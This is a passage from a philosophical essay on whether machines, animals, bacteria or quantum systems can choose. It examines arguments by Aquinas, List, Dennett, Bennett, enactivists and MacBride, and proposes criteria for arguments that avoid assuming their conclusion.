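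Evidence about a system's inner structure can also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can fold, giving up the hand, or call, matching his bet and comparing cards. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he is very unlikely to have four tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he does have them. These explanations give her different beliefs and different values, but both lead her to call.

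We might find out by watching Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding. If she calls against four tens, she seems to want him to win. But this assumes that she understands what she sees and acts sensibly on it. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code instead. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* one half.

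Even then, we would have to know that the part of the program labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. We could find out from its functional role. It works like a belief if it changes with the evidence about who will win and affects every decision for which this matters, whereas a state that determines whether she tries to win or lose, without changing her estimate of who will win, works like a value. We could then alter each state separately and see what changes, much as researchers did for remembered value when they damaged rats' insular cortex. This is easier for a short program than for a brain or a large trained network, where researchers have to find the relevant states before they can interpret them.

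## When does an argument about machines assume its conclusion?

Suppose engineers find one internal state in a robot taxi that tracks the traffic and another that determines whether the taxi prefers quick or cheap routes. Anna says the taxi still doesn't choose its route, because only living things choose. Ben says of course it does, because choosing just means picking one route out of several. They agree about everything that happens inside the taxi, so inspecting it further won't settle their dispute.

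An argument assumes its conclusion, or begs the question, when it relies on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Anna's premise that only living things can choose is like this, since anyone who wonders whether a taxi can choose is also wondering whether that premise is true. Ben's premise has the same problem. A coin-sorting machine also drops each coin into one of several tubes, and someone who doubts that the taxi chooses will doubt that this is enough for choosing. Both could improve their arguments by giving reasons for their premises. Anna might say that choosing requires caring about something and that only living things have anything to care about. That might be false, but we could examine it without first deciding whether taxis can choose.

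A disagreement about a definition is different, because people mean different things by the same word. According to List, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum define free will in one place as "the ability to violate physics", which no person or machine has. In the same paper they define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, and say that any machine with a certain kind of artificial brain can do this. They haven't contradicted themselves, but using two words could avoid confusion.

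Anna could also make her claim true by definition, by using "choose" only of living things. But she would be wrong to infer from that definition that nothing in the taxi resembles what happens in a passenger who decides between the motorway and the back roads.

### Powers that only we have

One way to exclude machines is to describe the conditions for choice as powers of human or living minds. List quotes a 2004 paper in which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders say that free will depends on special internal states that only humans, "and perhaps super-human beings", have. Restricting the states to these beings doesn't help us find out whether a robot could have them, because for that we need to know what the states do.

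Floridi and Sanders argue that a machine could be a moral agent without free will or mental states, so they weren't using this premise to show that machines can't act. They also grant that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. List thinks they may agree with him about more than the wording suggests. This seems right, because much of the disagreement is about what to call free will.

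List also quotes Keith Farnsworth, who wrote in 2017 that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they aren't "Kantian wholes". A Kantian whole is a thing whose parts produce and maintain one another, as an animal's organs do. This is a better condition because it doesn't exclude machines by definition. A robot that rebuilt its own parts could meet it, and if a robot fails it, we can say why. Farnsworth still has to explain why choosing requires such parts.

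The old analysis can assume its conclusion in the same way. Defining "understanding" as a power of the immaterial human soul implies that no machine understands its options. If the word instead means representing what one could do and what would follow, we have to investigate whether any machine does this.

### The dog, the arrow and the clock

Another way to exclude machines is to credit their makers for whatever looks like reasoning. Aquinas does this with animals. In *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, he considers the objection that a hound seems to reason by elimination. A hound chasing a stag comes to a crossroads where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at the first two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing.

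Aquinas answers that when one thing moves another, the mover's power shows in the movement. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it could reason, but the archer did the reasoning. The same is true of clocks and other machines. Natural things are related to God's art as machines are to human art, so the order in the hound's behaviour comes from God's reason, and the hound itself does not reason.

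If we already believe that the hound doesn't reason, God's design explains why it seems to. But this explanation gives us no reason to believe that the hound doesn't reason, because God could also have made a hound that does. Aquinas thinks that God made people too, and he doesn't conclude that their reasoning is really God's.

The reply works no better if we put natural selection in God's place. Perhaps the hound eliminates roads because its ancestors caught more prey that way, but human reasoning has a similar history. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses an illness by ruling out the alternatives learned to do so at medical school, but her teachers didn't make the diagnosis. If having a maker or a teacher were enough to prevent a creature from choosing, no evolved or educated creature would choose anything.

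Aquinas is right that the archer directs the arrow. The archer saw the target and worked out where to aim, and if the target moves after he shoots, the arrow flies to where it was. Similarly, a clockmaker settles in advance what the hands will do at every hour. The hound's path, however, depends on what the hound smells at the crossroads. If the stag had taken the second road, the hound would have followed the scent there, and even a breeder who had trained the hound perfectly couldn't have said beforehand which road it would take. We should credit the maker with a result if the maker settled that result, but not if the maker only supplied the ability to settle it. Appealing to God's foreknowledge of the stag and the crossroads doesn't distinguish the hound from the traveller, because God would also have foreseen which ship the traveller would board.

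The computer scientist Arthur Samuel also credited the maker when he wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is true of a program that prints payslips, but it is less convincing for Samuel's best-known program, which learned to play draughts better than he could. He intended it to win, but he can't have intended a particular move that he would never have thought of.

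Samuel adds that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This assumes that nothing mechanical could have a will. In a passage List quotes, Daniel Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. Someone who accepts that description and also thinks people choose has no reason to accept Samuel's premise.

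Aquinas has two other arguments, which don't depend on who made the animal. The first is that nature has fixed an animal's appetite on one thing, so a sheep takes one grass and refuses another without choosing, just as fire goes up without choosing not to go down. The second is that all animals of one kind always act in the same way. Both claims are about what animals do, so we can check them. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets will turn to the lever for sugar, so its appetite seems less fixed than fire's upward motion. Aquinas could answer that nature has fixed what the rat wants in each condition it might be in. But then he would have to explain what more is involved when a person stops wanting pudding after two helpings.

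Acting in the same way isn't good evidence against choice. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks and always orders one at restaurants, so friends who know this can predict his order. If everyone shared his preference, everyone would order the same kind of drink, and each person would still have chosen it.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett offers a reason to think that having a designer can even help a creature qualify. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of every city he knows, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or let us predict what he will think of the next such city he visits.

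An animal might have many separate mechanisms that each happen to get it food, and have them all by coincidence. Bennett says we couldn't then explain its behaviour by its wanting food, because the mechanisms we had seen would give us no reason to expect others. We can explain its behaviour this way if it has the mechanisms because they get it food, whether they evolved or a designer put them in for that purpose. If the animal can learn from experience, the explanation works without either origin, because we can expect the animal to discover new ways to get food. A maker's purposes therefore don't rule out goals in the thing he makes, and they may be part of the reason we can use those goals to explain what it does.

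Bennett (1993) doesn't think that a creature's goals have to come from anyone else's. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he disputes Dennett's view that an animal has beliefs and desires only because of what natural selection "designed" it to do. He points out that people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. This shows that we can have good evidence of an animal's goals without knowing where the animal came from. It doesn't settle whether Dennett is right, since people also recognised gold before they knew what made it gold.

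### Calling a score a value

People who think that machines can choose may also assume what they want to show. They might argue that a chess program maximises a score, that a thing values whatever it maximises, and that the program therefore values winning. The second premise is plausible only to someone who already thinks that valuing is just maximising. It would also imply that every system has values, since for any system an observer can write down a reward function that its behaviour maximises, as Armstrong and Mindermann did for the fixed rule "take A".

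In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett learned from this how to protect his water pump, but few people would conclude that lightning values reaching the ground. He calls his collection of such examples a motley assortment that includes metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds".

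To avoid assuming the conclusion, we have to look at what the program's score does. A simple chess program scores how good each position is, partly by adding up points for the pieces, and chooses moves that lead to high scores. Suppose a queen counts for 9 points and a pawn for 1, and we reduce the queen to 0.5. The program will still identify the legal moves and its opponent's possible replies, but it will start giving up its queen for a pawn. The score works like a value in the thin sense, because it ranks the outcomes and the ranking determines what the program does.

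A loss function doesn't pass this test. Engineers use it to measure a neural network's errors during training, and they adjust the network to reduce those errors. After training, they could rewrite the function without changing anything the network does. Reproductive success is related to people in much the same way. Our ancestors left many descendants, but someone who uses contraception isn't failing to get what she wants.

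A trained network might still value something. List discusses an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a network trained only to minimize loss could develop states that work like beliefs, because accurate beliefs help it make good predictions. It could develop states that work like values for similar reasons. Those states would then be its values, whatever the loss function was, and we would have to look for them in the network.

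### Options that an explanation takes for granted

The most careful argument for admitting machines is List's. He defines free will by three conditions, and he thinks that, perhaps with some fine-tuning, they are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
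3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

A judge relies on roughly these conditions to distinguish a planned crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes. List explains the third condition with a committee vote. He intends to vote yes and raises his arm. The intention makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it and would still have raised his arm with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons doesn't make the difference, because many slightly different states would have gone with the same intention and movement.

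List proposes applying these conditions to people, animals and machines alike, by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that a system meets them. His argument about options begins with how we explain actions. When we explain a vote, for example, we assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, considered them in the light of her goals and chose one on that basis. List concludes that if we explain a machine's behaviour in this way, we must also assume that it has options.

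The argument looks circular because it assumes that the machine has options and then concludes the same thing. It would be worthless if all we knew was that someone had described a machine as choosing. List answers that the success of an explanation is evidence for what it assumes. Physicists assume that gravity exists when they explain why things fall, and the success of their explanations is a good reason to believe in gravity. The argument isn't circular as long as the explanation could have failed.

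An explanation can involve alternatives without implying that anything has a choice. Physicists can work out how light travels from air into water by comparing the possible paths and finding the quickest, but nobody infers that the light could have gone another way. List, drawing on work by Tim Miller, says that good explanations show why one thing happened and not another, as when we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. But we can also ask why a bridge collapsed instead of standing, even though the bridge had no options.

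List can answer that we have other explanations for light and bridges. He says we should call a system a choice-maker only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than any account that leaves choice out. In his view, a thermostat and a simple chess computer fail this test. A machine too complex for us to explain in any other way may pass.

But a system's complexity doesn't show that it makes choices. Nobody could predict tomorrow's weather by following every molecule of air, so meteorologists use pressure and temperature, and their explanations don't mention choices. To show that a machine makes choices, we would have to compare the explanation in terms of choices with the other broad explanations available. List also suggests that engineers should build machines that act on stable beliefs and goals, because we could then understand them more easily. This may be good advice, but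 it isn't evidence that any machine already works that way.

Even a successful explanation may not tell us which options a system has. List says that someone who acts out of compulsion lacks free will. But we can often explain a compulsive thief's behaviour by her beliefs and desires. For example, she waits for the guard to turn round because she wants the scarf and thinks he would stop her. If every such explanation implied that she could have left the scarf alone, compulsion would be no obstacle to her free will. List could sensibly say that she has options only about when and how to steal, but we can't learn this from the form of the explanation. We have to find out what would lead her to do something else.

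Suppose a driverless taxi is about to reject a route. If we make that route much better and the taxi then takes it, we have some evidence that it was responding to that option. If changing the consequences of the other routes never affects which route it takes, the taxi may not represent any alternatives, even if we find it convenient to describe it as choosing.

### Dennett's stance

List took his method from Dennett but made an important change to it. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the stove. We can rely on the thing's design, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this last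 approach the intentional stance.

For Dennett, a system that we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". List treats success with the stance only as an indicator that the system is an agent. A driving licence similarly indicates that someone can drive, but it doesn't make her able to, and she could have one without the ability. So for List it makes sense to ask whether a system that we explain very well as an agent really is one, while for Dennett assessing the predictions settles the question.

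Someone who uses Dennett's definition isn't begging the question when she says that a predictable chess computer has beliefs, because on his definition that is what having beliefs means. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett claimed only that we could decide whether something is an intentional system without deciding whether it really has beliefs. When he later said that there is nothing more to believing than being such a system, he needed an argument that his definition matches what we ordinarily mean by belief, and he tries to give one in *True Believers*.

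Dennett starts with a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew that it wouldn't move and invented the beliefs and desires to fit.

He then considers a thermostat that can "believe" that a room is too cold. Its state is hardly about rooms, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and the more natural it is to say that it has beliefs about heat. This is a good argument that we can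 learn something about what is inside a system by predicting its behaviour successfully. It doesn't show that nothing else is necessary for belief, because a sceptic could accept every addition and still ask for something more. She would then have to say what it is and why people need it.

A second difficulty is that predictions depend on who makes them. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Dennett imagines Martians who could predict people just as easily from physics. He thinks it would be intolerable if the same creature were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would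 have been almost the same. Someone who sees only the particles doesn't see what these movements have in common.

### One mechanism or many

Bennett turns this idea into a condition by saying that a belief-desire explanation is legitimate only if it brings together cases that no single mechanism covers. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism accounts for all its behaviour. Its switch closes when it cools to 66 degrees and opens when it warms to 70, so Bennett rejects the explanation that it wants the room to be at 68. An animal meets the condition if it runs, climbs, digs or keeps still to get food, guided by many different sights, sounds and smells, because we can't unify its behaviour without mentioning food.

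According to Bennett, Donald Davidson objected that an animal would then stop having beliefs as soon as we discovered how it worked. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether there is one mechanism, not on whether we have found it. If a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement turned out to explain every catch, he would give up the view that a chameleon catches flies because it wants to eat them. This makes his condition better than a test of whether we can explain a system without mentioning beliefs and desires, because a system can't pass just because we don't know how it works. Bennett also says that the condition doesn't depend on whether a system is an animal or an artefact, and that systems can meet it to different degrees.

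A chess program meets this criterion fairly well. When its queen is threatened, it may move her, block the attack or capture the attacker. The positions in which it does so need not share an arrangement of pieces, only the threat to the queen. List excludes a simple chess computer because we can describe it with a function that takes each position to the next. But such a function exists for any deterministic system, including people, if they are deterministic. List also admits in a footnote that if we need the program's scoring of moves to write the function down, we may not have eliminated the description in terms of choices.

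That doesn't settle whether the program chooses. Bennett offers his condition as necessary but not as sufficient, and he thinks a system's inner workings may also matter. His condition is about goals and beliefs, so a system could meet it without representing the option it turns down.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects instead that List confuses functional autonomy, a system's ability to pursue its goals without human intervention, with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. Developers could then escape blame by saying that the system decided. The paper proposes distinguishing three levels: functional autonomy, strong free will, and moral responsibility. Strong free will adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values, which the paper argues requires consciousness.

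List does separate free will from moral responsibility. He says responsibility requires both free will, as he defines it, and a capacity for moral thought. The danger that developers will escape blame doesn't bear on whether a machine chooses. If a manager gives an untrained employee a dangerous job, the employee's choices don't excuse the manager. The critique is also wrong to say that List treats beliefs and goals only as convenient summaries with no effects of their own, since his third condition requires them to affect what a system does.

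The paper's objection is more convincing as a complaint about List's use of the phrase "free will". The paper cites experiments by Joshua Shepherd and by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, which suggest that people attribute free will to robots only if they think the robots are conscious. If so, many readers will take "free will" to mean more than List means by it. But evidence about how people use the phrase doesn't show that choosing between two buses requires the power to revise one's ultimate goals. A three-year-old who chooses the red cup probably hasn't revised her ultimate goals.

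### An exclusion that is derived

An argument can exclude a kind of system without assuming that it doesn't qualify. For example, Adlam and colleagues try to show that no purely quantum system can be an agent. Their three conditions for agency concern modelling the world, predicting results and acting on the predictions. None of these conditions refers to quantum physics, and the exclusion comes from a theorem about copying.

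A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state $|0\rangle$, in state $|1\rangle$, or in a combination of the two called a superposition:

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle.$$

If we measure it, we find 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. Imagine a machine that copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ perfectly onto a blank qubit. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the machine does to a superposition whatever it does to each part, added together. When it tries to copy $|\psi\rangle$, it therefore produces

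$$\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

But two real copies of $|\psi\rangle$ would be

$$\alpha^2|0\rangle|0\rangle + \alpha\beta|0\rangle|1\rangle + \alpha\beta|1\rangle|0\rangle + \beta^2|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

These are the same only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is 0. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, for example, measuring two real copies would give different results half the time, whereas the two qubits from the machine always match. So no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem.

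Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent has to copy information at two stages. First, it copies information from its surroundings to build a world-model. It could remove a state from its surroundings instead of copying it, but then the state would no longer be there to act on. Next, it copies the model so that it can try out each action separately. A quantum system can make imperfect copies, but they get worse as it makes more of them. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random state averages 1/2, the best general method scores 5/6 for two copies, and its score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

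Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the system finds as many identical copies as it needs in its surroundings. It still can't reliably act on what it learns. Suppose it wants a qubit to be in state $|0\rangle$, and the qubits around it are all in a superposition that would give 0 with probability 3/4. It can leave a qubit alone or flip it, which would reduce that probability to 1/4. Their circuit tries each action on a separate copy and uses the results to control what it does to a third. The third qubit then gives 0 with probability only 5/8. The system would have done better to leave every qubit alone, but linearity prevents it from using the two trials to determine clearly which action is better.

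This argument doesn't assume its conclusion, because someone who had never considered quantum agents could accept both the conditions and the theorem. It also excludes much less than Anna's argument did. It doesn't exclude brains or ordinary computers, because they can copy information.

The argument's premises are still open to question. Adlam and colleagues say that an agent must compare at least two actions using separate models. One of their circuits tests only whether to flip the qubit and otherwise leaves it alone. They call it a "proto-agent", although with perfect copies it does as well on average as the circuit that tests both actions. Someone who looks at one house, finds it good enough and buys it hasn't modelled a second purchase either, yet we say she chose. Dropping this premise wouldn't remove every obstacle for the quantum agent, however. It would still need one copy to test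 and another to act on, and it still couldn't reliably turn the test into the right action.

Requiring an agent to reliably maximise expected utility is also stricter than the old analysis, since people who choose badly are still choosing. Adlam and colleagues show that a quantum system can't always pick the best action, but they admit that better circuits than the four they tested might exist.

The third premise is in the definition of "purely quantum". A system that knows in advance that every qubit it meets will be in state $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, never in a superposition, can copy them perfectly and meet all three conditions. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit and say that such a system is no longer meaningfully different from a classical one. They specify exactly what a system needs to succeed, and physicists can check whether it has this without first asking whether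 it is an agent. Evidence could therefore count against their claim, which would be impossible if they called any quantum system classical as soon as it succeeded. But their result applies only to systems that lack this advance knowledge, not to everything that people call a quantum computer.

### A rule for arguing about machines

These cases suggest four requirements for an argument about whether some new kind of system can choose:

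1. Fix the criteria on cases that people already agree about. The teacher who takes the bus because of the forecast chooses, and a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't. Bennett warns that our intuitions about strange and marginal creatures aren't worth much, so we shouldn't begin with a robot.
2. Justify each criterion without mentioning the disputed system. This is necessary because everything we agree is a chooser is also alive and made of cells, so agreed cases alone can't tell us whether these features matter. We need a reason to think that a chooser would be unable to choose without the feature in question.
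3. Apply the criteria to people in the same way, including small children and people acting from habit. If someone says that a machine doesn't choose because others gave it its goals, she should ask who gave her a liking for sweet things.
4. Say in advance what would count as failing. If every possible result would show that the machine chooses, or that it doesn't, no experiment on it can help.

For example, we might require that a chooser's act depend on what it expects from its options. The teacher meets this condition because she would walk if the forecast improved. We can defend the condition because if the forecast could never affect what she did, her understanding of the weather would play no part in her decision. Applied to people, it implies that the teacher who sets off for the bus stop on a Saturday out of habit hasn't chosen to go, which most of us can accept. A machine fails if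 it always does the same thing when we change what it expects from each option but leave its values alone, even when another option has become much better by those values.

People often add a condition for volition after a machine has met the existing ones. This can be reasonable, for example when someone discovers that a lookup table would pass her test and realises that she had meant to ask how a system produces its behaviour. But she should be able to explain what the new condition adds in cases that don't involve machines, and she has to apply it to the earlier cases of the teacher, the three-year-old and the rat.

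## Must a chooser be alive or conscious?

Anna, who denied that a robot taxi chooses its route, could argue that the taxi has nothing to lose or that it has no experiences. A bacterium has something to lose, but few people think it has experiences, so one of her reasons could be good even if the other is bad.

### Something to lose

Enactivists explain minds by what living things do to keep themselves going, with little or no appeal to representations. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from a description of an agent that they hope is uncontroversial: a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They draw three conditions from it:

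1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: the system regulates this exchange by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

A gas in a container fails the individuality condition, since only the container holds it together. A kitten benefits from the warmth when its mother lies next to it, but the mother does the warming. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but serve no goal of hers.

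An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. A woman who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as a woman who slips, and gravity supplies nearly all the energy in both cases. The dive is an action because the diver changed her own situation by jumping.

Norms are harder to explain. A planet can't fail to obey the laws of physics, but an animal can fail to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues trace this difference to metabolism. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that supply one another with components and build the membrane around them. Outside the network, each reaction would soon stop, a condition they call precariousness. A rock can remain a rock without doing anything, but a cell must do certain things to go on existing, and it can fail to do them. Sugar is good for the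 cell and poison is bad for it, even if nobody else cares what happens to it. A slow clock, by contrast, is bad only for the people who rely on it. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Metabolism is Barandiaran and colleagues' main example, but they don't require it. They define an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, helps to keep at least one other going, and would run down in isolation. The agent must also adjust its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain some of these processes, which could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Even these enactivists therefore say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that their three conditions don't mention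 being alive.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text it is processing, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The model fails the normativity condition because engineers define the errors that training reduces, and nothing is at risk for the model when it answers badly. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it waits for a prompt, though it has more control when it writes a plan and then follows it. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".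 But they grant that someone who defines minds by how they process information could comfortably count such systems as agents.

They add that a model can often find a mistake in its own answer if someone asks but otherwise doesn't notice it, which they take as further evidence that the models have no norms. This evidence is weak because a model that checks its work is no closer to having anything to lose, and they mention that engineers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models.

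The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar complaint in 1979, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was discussing why computers couldn't understand ordinary language, but Anna could say the same about choice. She might say that the taxi doesn't care whether it arrives, even though it ranks quick routes above slow ones.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out an irony in complaints of this kind. People used to deny that animals had minds because animals can't do things like arithmetic. Now that machines can do arithmetic, people deny that machines have minds because they lack the emotions and perception that animals have. This is a reason to ask why caring matters before we make it a condition of volition, though it doesn't show that machines care about anything.

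### Is having a stake the same as valuing?

A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, will say that having a stake in something is different from valuing it. Fresh fruit was good for sailors with scurvy before anyone knew it was, and some of them may not have wanted it. A creature can also value something that threatens its existence, as a woman does when she runs into a burning house to save a stranger's child.

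Barandiaran and Almendros have an answer to the second example. They think people's norms come from both their metabolism and a network of habits that also has to keep itself going. One of them writes that he wants to analyse GPT well because he identifies as a philosopher. Similarly, the woman may have run into the house to remain the kind of person she was.

But suppose a philosopher gets tired of philosophy and retrains as a nurse. If this also preserves her identity at some deeper level, "preserving one's identity" seems to mean little more than acting on one's values. If it doesn't, she has chosen against the identity that was supposed to supply her norms.

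Or suppose the teacher learns that she can no longer die or be harmed. She would still prefer to keep her books dry and would still check the forecast before deciding whether to walk. An enactivist could reply that she acquired her preferences when she was vulnerable. That is probably true, but it explains how she came to have values and doesn't show that a chooser must be vulnerable now. Other systems might acquire values in other ways.

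The cases that Barandiaran and colleagues use don't settle whether a system's norms must come from its own precariousness. The old analysis also implies that the patient with Parkinson's disease hasn't chosen her tremors, because nothing in her favours them. Nor has the kitten chosen that its mother lie down, because its wants don't make her do it, and the gas hasn't chosen anything, because it has no wants. To test the requirement, we would need a system that represents its options and acts on its preferences but isn't precarious. The taxi may be such a system, but it is the one we disagree about.

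Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. The argument shows that some observers must have boundaries of their own, but not that every agent must produce its own boundary, since a single observer that did so would stop the regress.

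So they do argue for their conditions, relying on how people use words like "action", and they call the definition a proposal they may have to revise. Their argument gives good support to the claim that agents act on norms. But the claim that norms must arise from the system's own precariousness goes beyond ordinary usage, and anyone who makes it a condition for *choosing* without further argument is stipulating it. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactivists define value and norms. It is easy to confuse what is good for a system with what the system favours.

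The individuality condition adds something useful to the old analysis, which covers what a chooser must have but not where one chooser stops and another begins. Barandiaran and Almendros are right to ask which part of a chatbot would be the agent. A functionalist can look for a stable set of states that work together to produce what the system does. If there is no such set, the machine may contain understanding and valuing without any one thing that chooses.

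### A bacterium, a thermostat and natural selection

Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards food. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a roughly random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so it generally moves towards the food. It detects the rise through chemical changes in its receptors, which act as a short memory and let it compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movement through space, and registers only that a quantity is going up or down.

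The bacterium's chemical memory might count as a representation, since it guides what the bacterium does and can perhaps be wrong. But it represents how much food there has been, not what would happen if the bacterium tumbled. The teacher would walk if she expected better weather, but the bacterium has no expectation about tumbling that we could change. It may act, in a minimal sense, but it doesn't choose. The conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues give therefore aren't sufficient for volition, though this is no objection to them as a definition of agency, which is what they were meant to be.

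A bacterium can also approach things it doesn't need. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. Barandiaran and colleagues' own example is a bacterium whose movements depend on its metabolism and are more closely connected with its survival.

A thermostat works in a similar way, but somebody else set it to 20 degrees and a cold house does it no harm, whereas a bacterium that goes the wrong way may starve. The bacterium therefore meets the enactivist conditions and the thermostat does not. Being alive gives the bacterium a stake in what happens, but it has no better grasp of alternatives than the thermostat.

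Natural selection, which people also speak of as choosing between variants, isn't a chooser on either account. It has no boundary to maintain, and nothing goes wrong for it if every species dies out. It doesn't represent options either, since a variant has to exist before it can do well or badly. In the sooty cities of nineteenth-century England, dark moths became common because birds ate more of the pale ones. Nothing in that process represented a dark moth before there was one. Unlike a chess player who gives up a pawn to win a queen later, natural selection can't favour a harmful variant because of what it might lead to.

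### Does choosing need experience?

List deliberately leaves experience out of his account of free will. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that an agent who fitted the account might be unable to choose anything, because none of its thoughts would have a definite meaning.

MacBride thinks that what it is like to have a thought makes its meaning definite for the person who has it. He gives the example of the sentence "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond." A listener can't tell whether the speaker wants to go to Walden Pond or just wants to copy a desk that used to be there, but the speaker knows which she means. MacBride also uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and no amount of observing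 the speaker would show the linguist which is meant.

MacBride then considers a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described, and calls him Pierre. Pierre has to choose between joining the Free French forces in England to avenge his brother and staying at home to console his mother. MacBride says that Pierre understands the thought "I love my mother" because he knows what it is like to look after her and to feel proud when she thanks him. He has some idea of what killing would be like because he once put down a sick pet. According to MacBride, without experience Pierre couldn't tell what his own thoughts meant, so he couldn't work out which option he preferred and would be in a permanent state of "choice paralysis".

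This argument assumes that Pierre must interpret his own thoughts as a listener interprets a sentence. List describes agents from the outside, but it doesn't follow that agents know themselves only from the outside. On a functionalist account, Pierre's thoughts can affect him without his first interpreting them. One thought leads him to pack for England and another leads him to unpack, and this difference in effect helps to make them thoughts about different options.

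A thought's meaning also needn't be perfectly definite to guide a choice. A diner who prefers rabbit to lentils will order the rabbit whether her thought is strictly about rabbits or about rabbit parts. She needs thoughts that distinguish the rabbit from the lentils, and hers still do under Quine's odd translations. MacBride rightly says that Pierre's memories help him predict how each life would suit him. But people also choose things they have never experienced, and MacBride himself says that Pierre could learn a good deal about joining the forces by asking others.

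Experience also seems unlikely to make meaning as definite as MacBride wants. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His experience of thinking about elms might have been just like his experience of thinking about beeches, but he still meant different trees by the two words. A rival theory, which MacBride attributes to Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, is that thoughts get their content from what causes them. MacBride objects that the same rabbit could cause thoughts with countless different contents, but he admits that his challenge succeeds only if experience determines content.

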